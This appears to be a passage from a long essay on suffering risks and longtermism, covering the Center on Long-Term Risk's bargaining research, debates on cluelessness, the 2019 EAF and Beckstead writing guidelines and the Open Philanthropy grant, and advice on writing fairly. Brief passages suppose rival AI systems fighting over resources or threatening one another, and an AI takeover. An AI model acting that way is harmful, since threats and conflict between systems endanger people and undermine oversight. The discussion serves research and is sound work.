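The centre's other main project concerns bargaining. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining turns out. Suppose two AI systems are competing for 100 units of resources, and a fight would destroy 60 units and leave each side with 20. They could agree in advance to take 50 each whenever they would otherwise have fought. Neither has to give up its demands in cases where they would have reached a deal anyway. However, a system that no longer risks a destructive fight may bargain more aggressively. The Center on Long-Term Risk has been studying when AI systems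 would fail to use such methods by default, and when attempts to promote them might backfire. For 2026, it planned to turn this work into specific requests to AI companies.

A third project, "strategic readiness", studies how to tell whether an intervention is robust, meaning that it would still reduce s-risks if some of our assumptions were wrong. The reason for the project, according to *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025), is that many intuitive approaches backfire. The centre's plan for 2026 included looking for ways its own work on personas and bargaining could do harm, and for events that would show when it was safe to act.

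All this comes from a small organisation, which wanted to raise $400,000 for 2026 and hire one to three experimental researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published many of the replies to Ord and other critics discussed earlier, works more on ethics and broad strategy. Others in the field recommend concentrating on risk factors that make many s-risks more likely, such as sadism among powerful people, much as a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease it would have caused.

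### Whether anyone can tell what helps

MacAskill suspects that securing good things deserves more work than reducing s-risks, partly because s-risks are hard to reduce. He adds that this difficulty has led many people concerned with s-risks to conclude that they are "clueless", meaning that they cannot tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. This is different from not knowing whether the future itself will be good.

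He cites *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), in which Jesse Clifton explained why he was stepping down as the centre's executive director. For six years Clifton had thought reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world, but he had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether work intended to reduce them increases or decreases expected suffering. Gloor's point about threats shows how this could happen. Making an AI care about suffering would prevent neglect, but it would also give rival systems something to threaten. If we can't weigh those effects against each other, and against any that nobody has thought of, we can't say whether the work helps.

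Clifton wrote that the other researchers on his team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had reached a similar view, but that the rest of the staff and the board had not. The announcement therefore supports "some s-risk researchers" better than MacAskill's "many". It also helps MacAskill's case less than it seems to, because Clifton thought it plausible that we are equally clueless about how to increase total welfare. If so, the same argument would count against work to make good futures better, and MacAskill would need a reason to think that the effects of that work are easier to predict. Clifton moved towards funding animal welfare, though he wasn't confident that this avoided the problem either.

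His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, replied in the same announcement. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict, that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, and that the low probability of s-risks makes it harder to find robust ways to reduce them. They remained convinced that the centre's work should continue, and said they would refine its strategy in response to these problems. That plan is reasonable if more research can show which actions are robust, but less promising if the main problem is considerations nobody has thought of, because researchers can't test for those.

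Taylor left the centre later in 2025 to join Forethought. She says she left mainly because she does not hold suffering-focused views and thought she could do more good on other long-term priorities. She had not decided that s-risk work was hopeless.

Other defenders of work on s-risks say that we can act on general evidence without predicting the distant future in detail. Less cruelty among powerful people and more willingness to compromise seem likely to help in most circumstances. Vinding argued, as described earlier, that compassion gives us reason to act even when we can't predict the long run. Neither reply shows that a particular project reduces expected suffering, which Clifton doubted. But the first gives some reason to prefer broad improvements to elaborate technical plans.

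MacAskill's comparison with s-risk work appears only in a footnote, so it would be wrong to cite his whole series as an argument against that work. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because either thinks such futures are very unlikely in absolute terms.

### The EA Forum's debate week

From 17 to 23 March 2025, EA Forum users voted, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, on the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...". In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) told voters to consider where the next available person or donor would do the most good. "Our" extinction meant the end of all intelligent life from Earth, and work on improving futures had to use means other than preventing extinction.

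The ambiguity of "extinction", described in the first section, led people with similar concerns to vote on opposite sides. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the danger from AI deserved the most attention, but voted against the statement because he expected intelligent life from Earth to continue in some form after an AI catastrophe. William Kiely voted for the statement, ignoring the definition of "our" because he thought it departed completely from the common-sense meaning. Tremlett considered changing the definition during the week so that a takeover by AI systems with no moral value would count as extinction. A vote against the statement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the voter favors working on s-risks, or even that they put human survival second.

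The organisers' later post, *Best of*, shows the final spread of votes, but the voters' reasons are more informative. Several who agreed with the statement said that improving the future might matter more but seemed much harder. Robi Rahman argued that dangerous technologies will arrive soon, so we should survive them first and improve the future afterwards. He also raised the best objection to his own argument, which is that humanity's long-term values might become fixed when superintelligent AI arrives. Among those who disagreed, Matthew Barnett thought there were very few plausible ways for all intelligent life from Earth to disappear within a century.

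Suffering-focused voters reasoned in different ways. Some feared that survival would multiply suffering. Devin Kalish cared more about preventing the worst outcomes than promoting the best, but counted extinction among the outcomes to prevent and leaned slightly towards the statement. John Salter expected the far future to be bad on average. When another user asked why he didn't try to make extinction more likely, he answered that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. DiGiovanni thought that another voter's answer, "I genuinely have no idea", was the most honest one from an impartial point of view.

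Any forum user could vote, so the voters were not a representative sample of experts. Tremlett also asked people not to discourage low-effort comments. Most users come from effective altruism, where arguments for preventing extinction have long been influential, and voters could read one another's reasons before deciding. The organisers invited MacAskill, Mogensen and three others to a written symposium during the week, but every vote counted equally, whether it came from a specialist in population ethics or someone new to the question.

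## What the 2019 writing guidelines ask, and the dispute over them

In 2019, people on both sides of this disagreement wrote guidelines for their own authors on how to discuss the long-term future with the other side's concerns in mind. Nick Beckstead wrote the guidelines for people writing about existential risk. His dissertation had argued that the far future is overwhelmingly important, and at the time he worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote the guidelines for people writing about suffering-focused ethics. EAF was a group of non-profit organisations that prioritised reducing suffering, and its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, later became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

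Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) date the first version of *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* to March 2019 and explain that Beckstead wrote his guidelines in response. They ask authors to follow the advice in all public communication, from social media to scholarly publications, so it also applies to academics who have never worked for EAF.

Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, last updated on 3 July, mainly for organisations in the effective altruism community. Five of them endorsed the document: Open Philanthropy, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman also endorsed it. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at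 Oxford, is not among the listed endorsers. Knutsson quotes a message from Stefan Torges of EAF suggesting that the institute had reservations because of its academic position.

Neither side meant to publish, and both asked readers to get permission before passing the documents on. Knutsson, then affiliated with the Foundational Research Institute and studying for a doctorate in Stockholm, received both in July 2019 and criticised them in an essay on 16 October. The EA Forum (2019) archive lists a thread from the next day with nearly the same title, which drew 24 comments. In December, EAF published its plans for 2020 and then released both documents, because some people in the community had said the guidelines should be public. EAF's published copy dates the decision to publish to December 2020, presumably a slip for 2019.

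### Beckstead's requests

Beckstead asks writers to go out of their way to mention what matters to suffering-focused readers, even if it matters less to the writers themselves. Above all, they should acknowledge that the future might go badly, perhaps with a great deal of suffering, even if humanity avoids early extinction. He says this could happen if, for example, flawed cultures leave a lasting legacy, attempts to align AI fail, advanced AI systems fight one another, or a single power rules the world on bad principles.

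Under the guidelines, authors should not leave readers thinking that longtermism is only about extinction, or that a surviving humanity is bound to have a nearly ideal future, unless they are deliberately arguing for such a view, for example because they believe longtermists should work only on extinction. Beckstead also suggests mentioning other strategies, such as solving AI alignment, preventing an AI arms race and building a more inclusive and reflective culture.

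He asks authors to state any assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject. His examples include the assumptions that many flourishing generations would be very valuable and that future lives will be good on average. These are the moral and factual premises behind Bostrom's and Beckstead's calculations. When an author states both, readers who reject one don't have to guess whether the argument depends on it.

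Beckstead puts one request in bold because EAF considered it especially important. Where appropriate, authors should discuss ways to reduce astronomical harm, such as approaches to AI alignment that limit how bad a failure could be. He recommends this only if the author is comfortable with it, thinks it might help, and also follows EAF's guidelines, and if the audience is receptive to unusual ideas. An article for newcomers could therefore omit research on s-risks, though it should still admit that the future might go badly even if humanity survives.

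He wants authors to discourage extremism by bringing up moral uncertainty, moral trade and the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when several people could each take a drastic step alone and judge independently whether it would do good. The person who most overestimates the benefit is likely to act, even if everyone else holds back. If ten people each had a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one would act is about 40%.

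Beckstead shares a reading list from EAF that includes Gloor's analysis for downside-focused views. He suggests that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism ask Gloor or Jonas Vollmer, another EAF author, for comments. EAF later cited edits to *The Long-Term Future*, the introductory article used in earlier sections, as an example of better coverage of s-risks. Torges wrote in July 2019 that EAF had also commented on Ord's forthcoming book.

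When authors can't reconcile truth with cooperation, Beckstead wants them to put truth first. He would consider the advice counterproductive if it led people to present ideas as more plausible than they find them, or to cite work they don't think deserves it. Putting truth first spares authors from adding an insincere sentence about s-risks, but it does less to help readers when an author sincerely but wrongly thinks vast suffering is too implausible to mention.

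### EAF's reasoning about dangerous beliefs

Vollmer and colleagues think people who hold three beliefs together are particularly likely to do harm. They call the combination NNT, after the initials of its parts.

- **Negative future:** On its current course, civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism:** People should always maximise expected value from their own point of view, ignoring common-sense rules and what most others think.
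- **Taking ideas seriously:** People should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for creative, unconventional ways to achieve their goals.

They don't claim that everyone who holds all three beliefs will cause harm. But if the danger comes from the combination, making any one of them less common should reduce it. EAF regarded taking ideas seriously as central to effective altruism and did not want to discourage it in general. It already argued against unilateralism but expected some people to adopt it anyway, so it also decided to do less to promote the belief in a negative future.

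The wording of that belief doesn't quite capture the danger, because it concerns only what will probably happen. Someone who maximises expected value also considers how good or bad each outcome would be. In the invented example from an earlier section, the person who gave suffering a weight of 10 thought the future would probably be good but judged survival bad in expectation. She doesn't hold the first belief as EAF states it, but if she held the other two, she would have the same reason to act as someone who held all three.

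Optimism can also be dangerous in combination with the other two beliefs. Knutsson points out that someone who expects an astronomically good future might treat violence today as negligible in comparison. Beckstead partly recognises this danger, warning that discussing matters of cosmic importance in consequentialist terms can encourage harmful acts. But he asks writers only to add safeguards, not to say less about how good the future could be.

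EAF knew of no specific case of wrongful aggression when it wrote the guidelines, and it offered no evidence of how often reading about a bad future leads people towards violence. The Palm Springs bombing six years later gives the worry some support, but one attack isn't enough to establish how large the risk is or whether more careful essays would have reduced it.

### EAF's requests

Vollmer and colleagues want authors to ask whether any reader could finish a text thinking it might be a good idea to cause human extinction or to sabotage efforts to prevent it. Authors should also consider how their ideas might sound after several people have repeated them. EAF considers content riskiest when it praises attempts to make extinction more likely, draws attention to the option of destroying the world or suggests how to do it. If such ideas are central to a text, the author should reconsider publishing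 it.

More controversially, the guidelines recommend that authors generally write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall, but allow them to circulate more sensitive work privately among researchers. The summary in the September 2019 version tells authors to discuss practical measures "instead of saying how the future could be bad", but the summary in the version EAF later published only asks them to consider doing so. Knutsson suspects that EAF had already softened some of its language between July and September, after he complained, but EAF would not give him the July text to check.

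EAF asks authors who still want to publish on fundamental questions to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their position and, where appropriate, to add that many effective altruists accept those arguments. It suggests citing works such as Beckstead's dissertation on the ethics, and Shulman's argument that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient on the forecast. When writing about present-day suffering, authors might appeal to quality of life, or to the general agreement that suffering is bad, without mentioning suffering-focused views.

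EAF also asks authors to promote compromise. It asks them to consider acknowledging that preventing extinction and making a good future better are other ways to improve the long-term future. It also asks them to use graphic descriptions of suffering or dystopia only where essential to the point. Such descriptions can provoke rash decisions and make a bad outcome seem more likely than it is, so authors should consider adding context and caveats.

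Vollmer and colleagues, like Beckstead, put honesty above cooperation when the two conflict. They don't ask anyone to lie or endorse the opposing arguments. In their checklist, they suggest picturing the "least sophisticated reader" and asking whether that person would come away with a darker view of the future than the author holds.

In their advice about forecasts, Vollmer and colleagues say that most researchers focused on reducing suffering believe on empirical grounds that the long-term future will be very positive. This may surprise readers who equate suffering-focused ethics with pessimism. Vollmer and colleagues infer that the best case for working on s-risks depends on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people do this work. They cite no survey, and "very positive" goes further than the more cautious estimate in the Center on Long-Term Risk's own essay. We can use the remark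 as evidence of EAF's impression of its colleagues in 2019, but not of what researchers believe now.

### The shared position on violence

Both documents contain nearly the same statement, that the effective altruism community does not welcome people who commit or advocate acts that are violent, severe and plainly contrary to ordinary morality, whatever good they hope to achieve. Beckstead gives the example of robbing a bank at gunpoint to donate the money. The statement doesn't cover lying to a charity's donors, which isn't violent, or shoving someone at a conference, which isn't severe, though he thinks many acts of these kinds are wrong.

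Readers of both documents are also supposed to report anyone who is seriously considering or seriously discussing such violence, although discussion alone would not be grounds for exclusion. It would be odd to apply this to philosophers who discuss R. N. Smart's example of a ruler who painlessly kills everyone, because analysing an imaginary case is different from proposing to act on it. Neither document makes that distinction explicit, though, and Vollmer and colleagues say only that they will try to balance open discussion against the danger of encouraging aggression.

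### The million-dollar grant

In July 2019, the month Knutsson received the guidelines, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF a two-year grant of $1 million. Spread evenly, the grant would have covered about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. Beckstead was one of the two Open Philanthropy staff members who investigated the grant.

Knutsson claims that the guidelines discouraged pessimistic views about ethics and the future, and asks whether the grant was partly meant to do the same. He quotes a message in which Torges called the two documents a "coordinated effort" and said EAF would do less to promote pessimism about the future and s-risks. Torges thought this worthwhile because more widely read texts would now take EAF's perspective into account. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its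 guidelines. He also says he was given to understand that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

Knutsson reports that Torges asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue it. Knutsson also says Vollmer told him that if a forum user had framed a question in terms of world destruction, Vollmer might have discouraged the user from posting it. Torges also contacted a professor who had announced a seminar on pessimism about the future, but Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said, so this is weak evidence of pressure. Knutsson does not attribute malicious intentions to anyone at EAF.

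The funder's public explanation of the grant, *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), does not mention the guidelines. In it, Open Philanthropy says it shares the value of preventing suffering but is ambivalent about EAF's past work, because speculative, suffering-focused ideas can be counterproductive if they are not communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasise aims that different value systems share.

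Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, or on EAF not writing favourably about the idea that the future will be bad. By his account, a communications officer answered that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson put similar questions to Torges, who replied that he couldn't share further information and, a few days later, that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson summarises these replies because he did not have permission to publish them.

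The clearest evidence linking the guidelines to the Open Philanthropy grant comes from EAF itself. In December 2019, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the grant as an example. The guidelines also list access to large donors among the benefits of cooperation. It is fair to infer that the funder wanted more careful communication and that EAF expected to gain support by providing it. No published evidence shows that the guidelines were a formal condition of the grant.

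Knutsson also suspects that Beckstead and others exaggerated their fear of violence to suppress rival moral views. His main reason is that they have promoted theories that could also justify killing, which suggests inconsistency but doesn't show that the fear was insincere. A funder can reasonably decline to pay for writing it considers dangerous. But Beckstead helped assess the grant and wrote one of the two documents, and the other document recommended his dissertation to people who disagree with it. Outsiders therefore had good reason to want the arrangement disclosed from the start.

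His objection is strongest where the guidelines apply to scholarship. He says he understood from Torges that they were binding on people EAF employed or funded, although the text only encourages authors to follow them. A charity can decide what its staff publish in its name. But when it asks university researchers to avoid a thesis, or offers funding to those who do, readers can no longer assume that a lack of papers defending the thesis means few researchers find it convincing.

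### Whether the exchange was fair

When EAF announced its plans for 2020, a commenter on the EA Forum who had not yet seen Beckstead's document argued that the bargain seemed one-sided. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally already have reason to care about s-risks, so mentioning them is a small concession, but suffering-focused authors had to present arguments against their own ethics and stress moral uncertainty. The commenter asked whether Beckstead's document mentioned negative utilitarianism, lexical views or the asymmetry between creating happy and miserable lives.

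It doesn't discuss any of them by name, though it links to an essay arguing for suffering-focused ethics. The complaint is mostly right, although Beckstead does ask authors to disclose one moral assumption that people who accept the asymmetry reject, namely that creating many flourishing generations would be very valuable. But disclosing a premise is less demanding than presenting the best arguments against it, as EAF asks its own authors to do.

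Vollmer replied that the two documents make fairly similar recommendations, since both ask authors to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter to others while representing their own views honestly. He thought balanced writing would also make suffering-focused ethics more convincing to effective altruists, and said that most of the feedback EAF had received was positive and that EAF had now published both documents. The commenter still thought the documents asked different things of the two sides, but granted that the arrangement might be fair anyway. The commenter had already acknowledged that the arrangement could bring s-risks more attention, staff and donations, though it might be a loss for anyone who thought it important to promote suffering-focused ethics itself.

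The commenter also asked whether authors could openly argue for prioritizing other work over preventing extinction. Vollmer answered briefly that this seemed fine. He was more cautious about advocating voluntary human extinction, which he thought might inspire riskier writing, depending on the framing and context. So EAF did not interpret its guidelines as forbidding all criticism of prioritizing extinction prevention, though someone who read only the guidelines could have thought they did.

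In a later discussion, the same commenter argued that discouraging people from writing about bad futures could lead longtermists to underestimate how their projects might backfire, for example by preserving a bad future. The commenter found EAF's reasons plausible and wasn't sure that its guidelines were bad overall. Another participant first called Knutsson's essay unconvincing and strange, then decided that it contained some reasonable evidence of bias but overstated how strong that evidence was.

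The commenter's evidence includes a page featured by 80,000 Hours, which had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. The page called it unclear why there would be an asymmetry between creating happy and miserable lives, but cited nobody who had argued for one. An author could follow all of Beckstead's specific requests and still write that page, because he never asks for the best case for a rival moral view.

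In December 2019, EAF admitted that it had not sought feedback on the guidelines systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner. It did not withdraw the recommendations, but it promised to reassess their benefits and drawbacks at the end of 2020.

### Which rules deserve to be kept

A rule that makes a text more accurate should apply whoever wrote it, but a rule that only makes the other side more comfortable is optional. Safety rules can justify leaving something out, but never saying something false. The table sorts the main requests by these principles.

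| Request | Whose | Mainly serves | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge that a surviving future might contain great suffering | Beckstead | Accuracy | Keep whenever a text links survival to a good future |
| Do not equate longtermism with preventing extinction | Beckstead | Accuracy | Keep |
| State assumptions that the other side rejects | Beckstead | Accuracy | Keep, and apply to both sides |
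| Mention strategies other than preventing extinction | Beckstead | Diplomacy | Optional, unless the text compares priorities |
| Discuss ways to reduce astronomical harm | Beckstead | Diplomacy | Optional |
| Avoid leading readers to contemplate causing extinction | EAF | Safety | Keep |
| Leave out how the future could be bad overall | EAF | Safety and diplomacy | Reject when the text is about the value of survival |
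| Include the best opposing arguments | EAF | Accuracy | Keep, and apply to both sides |
| Say that many effective altruists accept those arguments | EAF | Diplomacy | Optional, since popularity in one community proves little |
| Promote cooperation and compromise | Both | Safety and diplomacy | Keep when a text recommends action |
| Put vivid descriptions in context | EAF | Accuracy and safety | Keep |
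| Put truth or honesty before cooperation | Both | Accuracy | Keep |

EAF's advice to leave out how the future could be bad overall is the hardest to defend. Suppose ten researchers study the question, and four conclude that survival is bad in expectation. If those four publish only practical advice while the other six publish their forecasts, an outsider will see six optimistic forecasts and no pessimistic ones. Putting honesty first doesn't prevent this, because nobody has said anything false. Circulating the pessimistic forecasts privately lets a few colleagues check the reasoning, but other critics can't look for mistakes in it.

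The advice makes more sense for texts that are not about the value of survival. A paper on how to stop AI systems making threats can explain the danger without estimating the value of the whole future, and the omission misleads nobody. When the value of survival is the subject, an author can address the safety concern by explaining that a bad forecast does not justify causing harm. This also addresses the unilateralism in the dangerous combination EAF describes, without hiding the forecast.

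An author can fairly appeal to the general agreement that suffering is bad if the argument needs nothing more, as in an article against cruelty to farmed animals. The appeal would mislead readers if the conclusion depended on a lexical view that the author had chosen not to mention.

### Whether the guidelines are still in use

It is unclear whether anyone still applies either document. EAF promised to reassess the guidelines but does not seem to have publicly announced that it renewed, revised or dropped them. The Center on Long-Term Risk became an independent charity in late 2021. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* entry, EAF is no longer active as of 2025, and the center carries forward a similar mission. This doesn't establish whether the center kept EAF's rules for authors.

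The endorsements of Beckstead's document also date from 2019, and the organisations that gave them may have changed their policies or staff since. A writer can accurately say that these groups endorsed the guidelines in 2019, but should check with them before describing the guidelines as current policy.

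## Drafting and checking a fair passage

The rules worth keeping from the 2019 guidelines cover what to include, but not how to build a passage. The order of work matters because a writer who starts by polishing a sentence may spend an hour on a claim the text never needed. Suppose a journalist's draft about an asteroid-tracking telescope contains the sentence "If we survive, trillions of people will enjoy wonderful lives."

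### Six steps, in order

She should first decide which claim the article needs. An asteroid big enough to end humanity would kill everyone alive, which is reason enough to look for it, so she can cut the sentence if she only wants to explain why the telescope is worth having. She might need it if she were arguing that the telescope deserves money before malaria nets do, because the answer could then depend on how many future people there would be. Even then, she would need separate support for the claims that future people matter, that survival would probably be good, and that preventing extinction comes first.

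Next she should name the position and the people who hold it. Her draft treats trillions of extra lives as an obvious benefit. Total utilitarians agree, but many other philosophers don't. Defining a group by what its members believe is safer than defining it by where they work, because people can work at an organization without sharing the views associated with it. Mia Taylor, for instance, helped lead the Center on Long-Term Risk without holding suffering-focused views.

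The third step is to write the moral premise and the forecast as separate statements, so that a reader can accept one and reject the other. The journalist forecasts that future lives will be wonderful but leaves out the moral premise that it is better for those people to exist than not. The word "good" often combines the two, since "most futures would be good" looks like a forecast but also depends on how much weight one gives to suffering.

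The passage then needs the strongest reply to a claim the argument relies on. If the argument assumes that future lives would be wonderful, factory farming is a relevant reply because it shows that a rich and inventive civilisation can cause suffering on a huge scale. The rarity of large asteroid impacts is irrelevant to that claim. The reply also has to fit the version of the view under discussion. R. N. Smart's example of a ruler who kills everyone is a serious problem for a strict negative utilitarian, but a poor reply to someone who thinks suffering counts three times as much as happiness and expects a happy future.

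The wording is worth adjusting only at this point. The journalist changes "will" to "could" because nobody knows what will happen. After five steps, the passage might read: "If humanity survives, trillions of people could live after us. Total utilitarians think this would be enormously valuable if those people were happy, but such a large civilisation could also contain terrible suffering." Some writers will find one of these ideas implausible and include it only because others take it seriously. Beckstead suggests in a footnote that such writers can be open about why they are discussing the idea. That seems better than leaving it out or pretending to find it convincing.

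The last step is to show the passage to at least one person who holds each view. Vollmer and colleagues include this in their checklist, along with the more ambitious option of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree write the text together. The writer can ask each reader, "Would you give this reason for your view?" If the answer is no, the passage probably contains an error. The writer doesn't need to change a conclusion just because a reader dislikes it. It is better to ask before publication. After CEA released the second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*, its editor apologised for not having consulted more widely and called this "clearly a mistake".

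### Five sentences to correct

| Faulty sentence | Corrected version |
|---|---|
| If we avoid extinction, the future is secure. | Avoiding extinction would keep a good future possible, but a surviving civilisation could still be tyrannical or contain great suffering. |
| Longtermists care only about extinction. | Longtermists think that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Many put preventing extinction first, while others work on how well the future goes if we survive. |
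| Suffering-focused thinkers want humanity to end. | People with suffering-focused views give special priority to reducing suffering. Some think an empty world would be better than certain possible futures, but that does not commit them to wanting extinction, still less to causing it. |
| S-risks are worse than extinction. | For people who give extreme suffering enough weight, some s-risks would be worse than extinction. Total utilitarians agree only if the resulting future would contain more suffering than happiness. |
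| The future will contain more suffering than happiness. (Offered as the suffering-focused view.) | Suffering-focused views give special priority to reducing suffering. Some people who hold them expect more suffering than happiness, but others expect the reverse and still want to prevent the worst outcomes. |

The first sentence presents a necessary condition as a guarantee. It also omits the possibility that a civilisation could survive this century and die out in the next.

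The second sentence is false because of the word "only", and it also confuses a general view with one way of acting on it. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* separates the two and presents the urgency of extinction risks as its writers' opinion about what follows from the view. A critic can fairly attribute that priority to 80,000 Hours, but not to everyone who accepts the general view.

The third sentence infers that people want extinction from how they rank outcomes. Vollmer and colleagues add to the practical reasons already given against any attempt to end humanity, arguing that the resulting mistrust would shut people like them out of work on AI alignment. Changing the sentence to "no suffering-focused thinker would welcome extinction" would overcorrect, though, since some people would welcome a painless end.

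The fourth sentence has no definite meaning until the writer states the values behind "worse". The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones, an s-risk that a total utilitarian would much prefer to extinction. Titles often have this fault because they have no room for qualifications. The reading list that Beckstead passed on from EAF includes a talk called "S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them". "Worst" depends on values that the title leaves out. "Existential" is too narrow, since Knutsson notes that only some s-risks are existential risks. A writer who cites such a title should state the missing values in the next sentence.

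The fifth replaces a moral view with a forecast. EAF reported in 2019 that most researchers in its field were optimists, which is evidence that the forecast doesn't define the group. The word "will" would be too strong even in a sentence about pessimists' forecasts, because *Axiological Cluelessness* raises doubts about long-range forecasting.

### Two published texts

Jess Whittlestone wrote *The Long-Term Future* for the effective altruism website in November 2017. She begins her argument by claiming that the long-term future "has enormous potential for good or evil". She lists reducing suffering risks among the ways to influence it, and points out that technological progress gave us factory farms as well as modern medicine. She writes that the whole future would be about 100 million times as important as the past century if life in the future is on average about as good as it is now. Because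 she makes this main forecast about the quality of future life explicit, readers who doubt it can see exactly where they disagree with her. She then spends a good part of the article on reasons why someone might not share her priorities.

Her summary drops the possibility of a bad future. She writes only that the future "has enormous potential" and that our descendants' lives "could be very good". Readers in a hurry will read only the summary. Adding "or very bad" after "very good" would fix the omission.

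Whittlestone mentions the suffering-focused view only in a footnote, where she says that people who care more about preventing suffering than about creating happy beings also have reason to improve the quality of the future. This is correct, and many introductions miss it. But it doesn't help those people decide whether to support work against extinction, which is her main example. The reasons she lists for not prioritising the long-term future include person-affecting views, doubts about expected value and the difficulty of predicting our effects, but not the possibility that survival would do more harm than good.

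In another footnote, Whittlestone worries that our descendants might become more powerful without becoming kinder, and so unintentionally cause animals more suffering. She thinks this has already happened, since people today probably care more about animals than their ancestors did but can farm them in vast numbers much more easily. This worry would have been the best reply to her forecast in the main text, where she gives only reasons for optimism, such as economic progress and growing altruism. If future lives were on average as bad as present lives are good, the same multiplication would make the future 100 million times as bad as the past century was good.

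One of her numbers is unfair to the other side because it understates the benefit of reducing extinction risk a hundredfold. She writes that making extinction less probable by one in a million could add up to 10,000 expected years of civilisation, a figure that appeared earlier in the case for preventing extinction. But her calculation multiplies one of two 1% chances of survival by 1.000001, which raises that chance by only one in a hundred million. A rise of one in a million would add about a million years. A sympathetic reader who checked the sum might have caught the error.

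Knutsson calls the chapter of the same name in CEA's handbook one-sided in its framing, citations and objections. Applied to the website text, the complaint is fair about the summary and the list of objections, but less fair about the rest. EAF later cited edits to the article as an improvement but did not describe them, so the item on suffering risks could be one of those edits or could have been there from the start. We would need to compare the earlier wording before citing that item as a success of the guidelines.

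In *Spare a Thought for the Distant Future*, a short opinion piece in Scientific American, Leonid Solovyev argues that humanity might spread through the galaxy. He asks whether we should care at least as much about the trillions of minds who could then exist as we do about people alive today. He says those minds would have both "suffering and joy", which is more than many short articles do. He also insists that a mind would matter just as much if it ran on a machine. Readers who accept that are a step closer to worrying about the mistreatment of digital minds, a danger he doesn't mention.

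Solovyev's question doesn't distinguish making people happy from making happy people, as Narveson's slogan does. He needs making happy people to be valuable, because he writes of minds "whose existence depends on our survival". He never states the premise that creating these minds would be good, or the forecast that their lives would go well. He also treats existential risk as only a risk to existence, a mistake described earlier. He presents "a galaxy twinkling with life" as obviously attractive, although wild animals on other planets might mostly live short and painful lives.

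An 800-word column has no room for a debate in population ethics, but one added sentence would have been enough, such as "Whether we should welcome so many lives depends on how they would go, and some might go terribly." Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity*, also a public essay, makes a similar point without technical language. It says that philosophers often discuss our power to create a wonderful future or to destroy ourselves, but less often our power to create unrelenting misery for far more people than have ever lived, and that the same technologies might lead to any of the three.

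### How much space a minority view deserves

Proportion is hard to settle by counting, because any count depends on a prior decision about whose opinions matter. In 2018, readers of CEA's handbook argued about how much space it gave each cause. One commenter on the EA Forum calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes, although only 16% of respondents to a survey of effective altruists had named it as their top cause. Another counted the staff of organisations that posted updates in the movement's newsletter, and found that about 66% worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% on global poverty and 12% on animals. He suspected that most of the first group worked on AI, which would make 45% look reasonable. Others objected that he had left out several animal charities, and that people who fight poverty at a government department or a large aid agency have no reason to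 send news to an effective altruist newsletter.

Five of the 189 people in the staff count worked at the Foundational Research Institute, which worked on s-risks. If space were given in proportion to staff, research on s-risks would get about eight pages in a 300-page textbook and 16 words in a 600-word news item. Eight pages might be enough, but hardly anyone could explain an unfamiliar view in 16 words without caricaturing it.

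CEA's editor gave a better reason for some of the space given to AI risk. The editor wrote that AI risk was unusual and easy to misunderstand, so it needed more background than global health or animal welfare. The same reasoning applies to s-risks, which are even less familiar. A writer who includes them needs room to explain them properly, though this doesn't show that they are more important.

A news item needs the minority view if leaving it out would mislead readers. For example, a report on a new vaccine fund can leave out suffering-focused ethics, but a report on a speaker's claim that survival guarantees a glorious future needs a sentence on who disputes it.

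A survey article, by contrast, is meant to map the arguments. Its author should give each distinct argument as much space as it takes to explain, and report separately how many people accept it, if that is known. Otherwise a view with few supporters but several good arguments will look as weak as one with few supporters and no good arguments.

Textbooks and reading lists need the most care, because students can't easily tell what is missing. Knutsson quotes a CEA syllabus whose section on the far future lists seven texts, three of them by CEA trustees. He says that all the texts except one neutral introduction broadly agree on the ethics, and that the list omits pessimists such as Benatar, Fehige and Wolf. He also describes a 2017 report on existential risk that admirably concedes that reasonable people disagree, but supports this only by citing Beckstead's dissertation, which defends the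 view in dispute. The report could have cited an opponent instead.

### When balance becomes false balance

A writer creates false balance by giving two claims equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. On factual questions, this is fairly easy to identify. An article that gives s-risks and extinction equal space should report that even DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction, or readers will assume the two are equally probable.

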